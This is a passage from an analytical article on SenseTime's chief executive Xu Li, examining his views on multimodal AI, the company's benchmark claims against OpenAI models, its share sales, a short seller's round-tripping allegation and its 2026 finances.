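Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, gives multimodality a smaller role than Xu does and has called it a "component". In a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 暗涌, he described mathematics and code as a natural testing ground for AGI because they are closed systems, like Go, in which a machine can check its answers and may reach high intelligence by teaching itself. He also said multimodality and learning in the real world might be necessary, so he hadn't ruled out Xu's position. DeepSeek has also built multimodal models, including Janus, which *SenseNova-U1* cites as an early attempt at unification that still relied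 on separate pathways.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero made its gains in mathematics on text alone, which supports Liang's order of priorities. Xu has the better case for tasks that depend on seeing, such as driving or reading a chart, though a developer could accept that and still treat vision as a component. He has not given evidence for his stronger claim, that seeing improves thought.

### Long tasks, jobs and risk

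By July 2026 Xu was talking less about where intelligence comes from and more about AI that produces finished work. At that year's WAIC, SenseTime launched U1 Pro, which makes posters, slides, infographics and storyboards. 证券时报's *商汤科技董事长兼CEO徐立：好的AI产品既扩展人的能力 更促进成长* quotes him as saying that multimodal AI had moved from producing single attractive images to generation that users can control, and then to "system-level delivery". At this stage the model understands a request, plans the work, produces it, then checks and corrects the result.

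He wants such tools to extend people's abilities without making them dependent. In 海报新闻's *商汤科技徐立：AI真正走向大众不是替代人 而是放大每个人的能力* (2026), his examples include a third-year university student whose short film, made on SenseTime's platform, had 150 million views. He also said Raccoon had more than 20 million users, 3 million of them active each week. 央视财经's *中国企业投身AI普惠徐立谈让所有人都能用上AI* (2026) quotes his view that low cost is the key to China's AI development and that AI tools shouldn't be the privilege of a few.

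These aims conflict somewhat. An assistant that delivers a complete slide deck saves its user the work of making one, but the user also misses some practice. Xu said that a product has long-term value only if its users become more capable, but the reports of his remarks don't mention any way to measure whether SenseTime's users do.

Xu expects routine, procedural jobs with a computer system at each end to disappear. IT之家 reports him saying that AI will "certainly" optimise them away, while 证券时报 has "may". He contrasted this with the World Economic Forum's forecast that 92 million jobs will disappear by 2030 and 170 million new ones will appear. Those figures, from the Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, also reflect factors such as ageing populations, the move to clean energy and slower economic growth. For AI and information processing alone, the report forecast about 11 million new jobs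 and 9 million lost ones. That is a net gain of 2 million instead of 78 million, which is much weaker support for Xu's optimism. He called the forecast only a small part of the picture, though, because he expects AI to create new kinds of occupation.

His safety comments in the same keynote were mostly practical. According to ITBear's *商汤徐立：无界创新拓展AI边界，有界守护引领普惠向善新征程* (2026), he said developers should keep training data safe and check models against one another, and that AI acting in the physical world should be limited by sandboxes (closed test environments) and restricted settings. He also called for international governance and mentioned SenseTime's work with the United Nations.

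Xu has said very little on record about loss of control or catastrophic risk. He doesn't mention them in his 2025 WAIC speech or in the New Year's Eve address that SenseTime published, and press accounts of his 2026 keynote don't mention them either. He may have discussed them elsewhere. His audience was certainly familiar with the subject, since Geoffrey Hinton had warned in a speech at the 2025 conference that AI could take control from people.

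SenseTime's 2022 governance white paper quotes a claim that the rules by which AI works have been beyond human understanding since about 2010. The company's 2023 ethics report lists "controllable technology" among its three principles and describes a strict review of each product's ethical risks. These are corporate documents and can't substitute for a view that Xu himself has not expressed.

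## How credible have SenseTime's claims been?

SenseTime tends to launch a model by comparing it with one of OpenAI's. Such comparisons were common in China at the time. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in October 2023 that ERNIE 4.0 matched GPT-4, and SenseTime made a similar claim about its SenseChat V4 in February 2024. By May, according to ChinaTalk's *Is the Hottest Model in China Any Good?* (2024), Baidu's model was well behind GPT-4 on SuperCLUE, a widely cited Chinese benchmark.

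### GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024

SenseTime made a stronger claim for SenseNova 5.0 on 23 April 2024, but the claim varied in strength within the release. In the English headline, SenseTime put the model "on Par with GPT-4 Turbo", OpenAI's best at the time. In a subheading, it wrote that the model "outperforms" GPT-4 Turbo, and in the main text that it matched or surpassed GPT-4 Turbo in mainstream tests. It listed knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding as the main advances. These claims appear in unsigned company text. Xu's quotation in the release is about the Scaling Law and doesn't mention OpenAI.

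In the release's example puzzle, a girl drinks half a cup of coffee, fills the cup with water, drinks half again, refills it and finishes it. Did she drink more coffee or more water? (She drank one cup of each.) SenseNova got it right, but a developer can always find one question that suits its model. SenseTime also reported first place on MMBench, a test of how well models understand images. Lin Dahua, now SenseTime's chief scientist, helped create MMBench, so the test was not fully independent, although many other developers use it.

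SuperCLUE provided better evidence. Its April 2024 report, translated in ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* (2024), still found GPT-4 Turbo significantly ahead of the best Chinese models. *中國評測機構宣稱中國大模型已正式超越 GPT-4 Turbo,中文表現更好* reports that SuperCLUE then tested SenseNova 5.0 on about 2,200 questions and gave it 80.03 points, against 79.13 for GPT-4 Turbo, a result SenseTime publicised. But the questions were in Chinese, and SenseNova was far behind GPT-4 at coding, one of the skills SenseTime had listed. SuperCLUE had also used the January version of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had replaced two weeks before the SenseNova launch.

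So the claim was roughly right for general work in Chinese and wrong for coding. It was also soon out of date, since OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May.

Investors were enthusiastic, and the shares rose by as much as 36% on 24 April, according to Caixin's *SenseTime Halts Trading in Hong Kong After 36% Stock Surge* (2024). HKEX's *Exchange Notice* (2024) records that trading stopped at 11:15 a.m. Yicai's *SenseTime Leaps After Chinese AI Firm Releases Updated LLM* reports that SenseTime said it had suspended trading under the listing rules and on the exchange's advice. The last price was HK$0.80, up 31.1%, or about 19 Hong Kong cents. The shares had sold for HK$3.85 at the listing.

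### GPT-4o, July 2024

At WAIC on 5 July 2024, Xu himself said that SenseNova 5.5 had surpassed GPT-4o on five of eight key metrics (Cao and Jiang, 2024, *China's AI competition deepens as SenseTime, Alibaba claim progress at AI show*). His data came from OpenCompass, a testing platform run by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which SenseTime's founder Tang Xiao'ou had headed until his death in December 2023.

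SenseTime also demonstrated SenseNova 5o, an assistant that could see through a camera and talk. It read staff name tags and described a soft toy, but took two to three seconds to answer, according to Liu (2024), in *SenseTime Sinks Despite Chinese AI Firm Launching Updated LLM*. OpenAI had said GPT-4o replied to speech in about a third of a second on average, though it had not yet released that voice mode to the public. SenseTime also had a commercial reason to mention OpenAI, which was about to block developers in China from its service. SenseTime was offering those developers 50 million free tokens and help switching.

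The shares fell 16.1% that day to HK$1.35. Neither Liu nor Cao and Jiang explain why. The most likely explanation is what happened in the weeks before.

 

The price had already climbed before the launch. It stood at HK$1.32 on 20 June, and uSMART's *港股異動丨商湯大升近14%,即將在AI大會上發佈“日日新5.5* (2024) reported a jump of nearly 14% in early trading one day as investors waited for the new model. The fall on 5 July implies a price of about HK$1.61 the evening before, so the shares ended launch day slightly above their level two weeks earlier. Some holders may have sold once the expected news arrived. This is a guess, but it fits the prices better than the idea that investors had tested the model and disliked it.

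### GPT-4o again, April 2025

At the launch of V6, Xu said it beat GPT-4o at fact-checking, numerical reasoning, data analysis and visualisation. Cao reports that Xu's data came from TableBench, a benchmark that has those four categories and asks only about tables. The result may well be useful for accounting, but it covers much less than Xu's list implied.

GPT-4o was also eleven months old by then, although OpenAI had kept updating it. Xu compared the reasoning model, V6 Reasoner, with OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. o1 was a reasonable choice because OpenAI did not release o3 until the following week, but Flash Thinking was not, because Google had already released the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March. Google reported a score of 81.7% for 2.5 Pro on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, against 75.4% for Flash Thinking. Anthropic's Claude 3.7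 Sonnet had been out since February.

### What outside testers found

The University of Hong Kong's business school tested both versions of V6 after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The school's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* covers hallucination, in which a model produces something plausible but false or ignores what the user gave it. Its *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts* ranks models by accuracy.

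| Model | Hallucination control: score (rank) | Reasoning: accuracy (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | 86 (1) | 91 (1) |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 73 (7) | 82 (8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 (9) | 75 (22) |
| GPT-4o | 67 (12) | 84 (6) |
| Qwen 3 | 63 (18) | 81 (10) |
| SenseChat V6 Pro | 59 (23) | 75 (22) |
| SenseChat V6 (Thinking) | 51 (30) | 80 (11) |

GPT-4o, which Xu said V6 had beaten, scored higher than both SenseTime models on both tests. Ten Chinese models, including some from ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, also hallucinated less than V6 Pro. V6 Pro's main weakness was factual accuracy, where it scored 41 to GPT-4o's 53, while it was four points behind at sticking to instructions and supplied text. The researchers found that reasoning models tended to hallucinate less, but SenseTime's reasoning model did worse than its ordinary one.

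These results don't refute the TableBench claim, which concerned other tasks, and OpenAI may have improved GPT-4o in the meantime. The accuracy ranking also oddly places Gemini 2.5 Pro level with V6 Pro. It includes models that can't process images, such as Llama 3.3 70B, so at least part of it probably tests reasoning over text, where SenseTime's strength in vision would help little. Still, the two rankings put SenseTime in the middle of the field, some way behind the leading Chinese developers.

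SenseTime's position in image generation is stronger. In August 2026 it said that U1 Pro matched OpenAI's GPT Image 2 in third-party and customer evaluations. In November SenseTime (2026) reported that U1 Pro ranked behind only the GPT Image 2 series on the DesignArena leaderboard, and well ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2.1. That ranking is slightly below a match, but very good for a company of SenseTime's size.

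SenseTime now compares its agent models with lighter competitors. It tested SenseNova 6.8-Flash-Lite against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on office tasks, and described the larger 6.8 Flash as among the leading "Flash-class" models. This is a fair way to compare cheap models, but it is a more modest claim than the one SenseTime made in 2024, when it measured itself against OpenAI's best.

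### Share sales

SenseTime sold new shares to selected investors five times between June 2024 and April 2026, raising about HK$13.7 billion before costs.

| Date | Price per share (HK$) | Raised (HK$ billion) | Nearby launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 1.20 | 2.0 | Two months after 5.0, two weeks before 5.5 |
| December 2024 | about 1.50 | 2.8 | Five months after 5.5 |
| July 2025 | 1.50 | 2.5 | Days before WAIC and V6.5 |
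| December 2025 | 1.80 | 3.15 | Same month as Kairos |
| April 2026 | 1.91 | 3.25 | Within weeks of U1 |

The law firm Slaughter and May (2024) advised the banks on the June 2024 sale, which was priced at a 9.1% discount (Futu, 2024). Slaughter and May (2024) also provides the figures for the December sale. The next agreement was dated 23 July 2025 (SenseTime, *Placing of New Class B Shares Under General Mandate*, 2025), and the buyer was Infini Capital Management (Tiger Brokers, *SenseTime Group Soars 5.62% on HK$2.5 Billion Share Issuance Announcement*).

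The first share sale clearly benefited from the rise that began with SenseNova 5.0, since its price of HK$1.20 was almost double the share price just before that launch. Otherwise, the timing of the sales shows little. Two of them came just before a launch, and SenseTime releases models so often that almost any date would fall near one. SenseTime also spends more cash than it earns, so it has to raise money regularly.

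### The round-tripping allegation

A more serious dispute concerns whether some of SenseTime's sales were real. On 28 November 2023 Grizzly Research, a US short seller, accused the company of inflating its revenue by "round-tripping".

If SenseTime invested RMB100 million in a small company that then spent the money on SenseTime software, SenseTime would record RMB100 million of revenue and still show an investment among its assets, although no outside money had come in. Such a purchase can be legitimate if the customer needs the software, receives it and pays a normal price. Grizzly alleged that in SenseTime's case the products might never have been delivered, according to Caixin's *Short-Seller Grizzly Accuses Chinese AI Software Firm SenseTime of Inflating Revenues* (2023).

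Grizzly relied on court documents, social media posts and unnamed insiders. Biometric Update's *Short seller sounds alarm on SenseTime revenues* mentions two court cases and a further allegation that senior SenseTime officials controlled several companies with undisclosed ties to the group. Grizzly had a financial interest in being believed, since short sellers make money when a company's share price falls, as Newsday explains. SenseTime's shares fell by as much as 9.7% before closing 4.9% lower.

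SenseTime told the stock exchange that Grizzly's report was "without merit" and that Grizzly had not understood SenseTime's business model or read its filings thoroughly. SenseTime also called the report a patchwork of old information, according to TMTPost, and said its board was considering what action to take. These replies are broad and don't address the two court cases.

GMT Research, a firm that looks for accounting problems in Asian companies, concluded that Grizzly's research did not support the accounting allegations. It also noted that SenseTime had not changed its auditor and that no directors had resigned. But it called SenseTime's very high receivables (money that customers owe) and the write-downs on them "problematic". It thought they meant at best that SenseTime was selling on poor terms, and at worst that it had inflated revenue in some way.

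No court or regulator appears to have ruled on Grizzly's main allegation since. SenseTime's accounts show that in June 2026 customers still owed it RMB3,261 million for sales booked before July 2023, or 46% of everything customers owed. SenseTime has set aside RMB3,277 million against unpaid bills of all ages, so it seems to have given up on collecting most of the old ones. Slow-paying city customers could explain this without any fraud, but SenseTime has not collected a large part of the revenue it reported in its facial recognition years.

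### Does the large-model business pay?

In a South China Morning Post video accompanying Cao and Jiang's July 2024 article, Xu expects SenseTime to turn a profit in two years with its generative AI business. If he made that forecast around the time of the article, he got the date right. SenseTime made its first profit, RMB617.3 million, in the first half of 2026, though a rally in AI-related assets helped cover operating losses, according to The Standard's *China's SenseTime posts first profit of 617 million yuan since listing* (2026).

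SenseTime's interim report shows how the profit becomes a loss once the company takes out items that it considers unrelated to its operations.

| First half of 2026 | RMB million |
|---|---|
| Reported profit | 617.3 |
| Remove unrealised gains on investments | −4,446.3 |
| Add back outside investors' share of funds SenseTime controls | +3,197.6 |
| Add back the cost of employee share awards | +225.4 |
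| Add back losses on a subsidiary's preferred shares | +20.1 |
| Adjusted loss | −385.9 |

The first two adjustments both concern investment funds in which outside investors hold most of the money. SenseTime controls these funds, so its accounts include their full gains and then deduct the outside investors' share. SenseTime's own share was RMB1,248.7 million, more than half of the RMB2,127.5 million it reported as "other gains".

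Another RMB521.0 million of those gains came from disposing of subsidiaries, and SenseTime left this in its adjusted figure. Without it, the adjusted loss would have been about RMB907 million. A simpler measure is gross profit minus selling, administrative and research expenses. On that basis, SenseTime lost RMB1,338 million, compared with RMB2,080 million a year earlier. This 36% fall is a real improvement, but much smaller than the 67.3% fall in the adjusted loss that SenseTime emphasised.

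About half of the improvement came from spending less on research, mainly on staff. Another 40% came from higher gross profit, which is more encouraging because it can grow with sales. Gross margin rose from 38.5% to 41.4%, and recurring revenue rose from 21.6% to 39.3% of sales. Gross margin for the first nine months of 2026 was 43.4%, which implies about 50% in the third quarter.

SenseTime's growth is harder to judge. Caixin (2025) reported that generative AI revenue rose 72.7% in the first half of 2025. Growth slowed to 28.2% in the first half of 2026. SenseTime then said in November that this revenue had more than doubled in the third quarter, so the slowdown may have ended. However, total revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only about RMB550 million, less than half the quarterly average for the first six months of that year, and this low base makes the growth look faster than it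 is. Token volumes are also a poor guide to sales. In July 2026 SenseCore was handling about 22 times as many tokens a day as a year earlier, while generative AI revenue had grown by just over a quarter.

Cash is the weakest part of the 2026 figures. In the second half of 2025 SenseTime reported its first positive operating cash flow since listing, after collecting a record amount from customers. In the next six months its operations used RMB763.7 million, more than in the same period a year earlier. Receivables, after provisions, rose by half to RMB3,762.9 million. At the end of 2025 customers still owed RMB1,896 million for purchases from the previous six months, and by June they had paid only about a third of it. SenseTime attributes the increase partly to the timing of collections, and payments may pick up again towards the end of the year, as they did in 2025. Its nine-month update included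 no cash figures.

SenseTime is in no immediate danger of running out of money. In June 2026 it had RMB13.0 billion in cash and term deposits, against borrowings of RMB6.1 billion. But it spent RMB2.3 billion on property and equipment in the first half of the year and relied on new money from investors to pay for its expansion. By the end of June it had already used more than four-fifths of what it raised in April.
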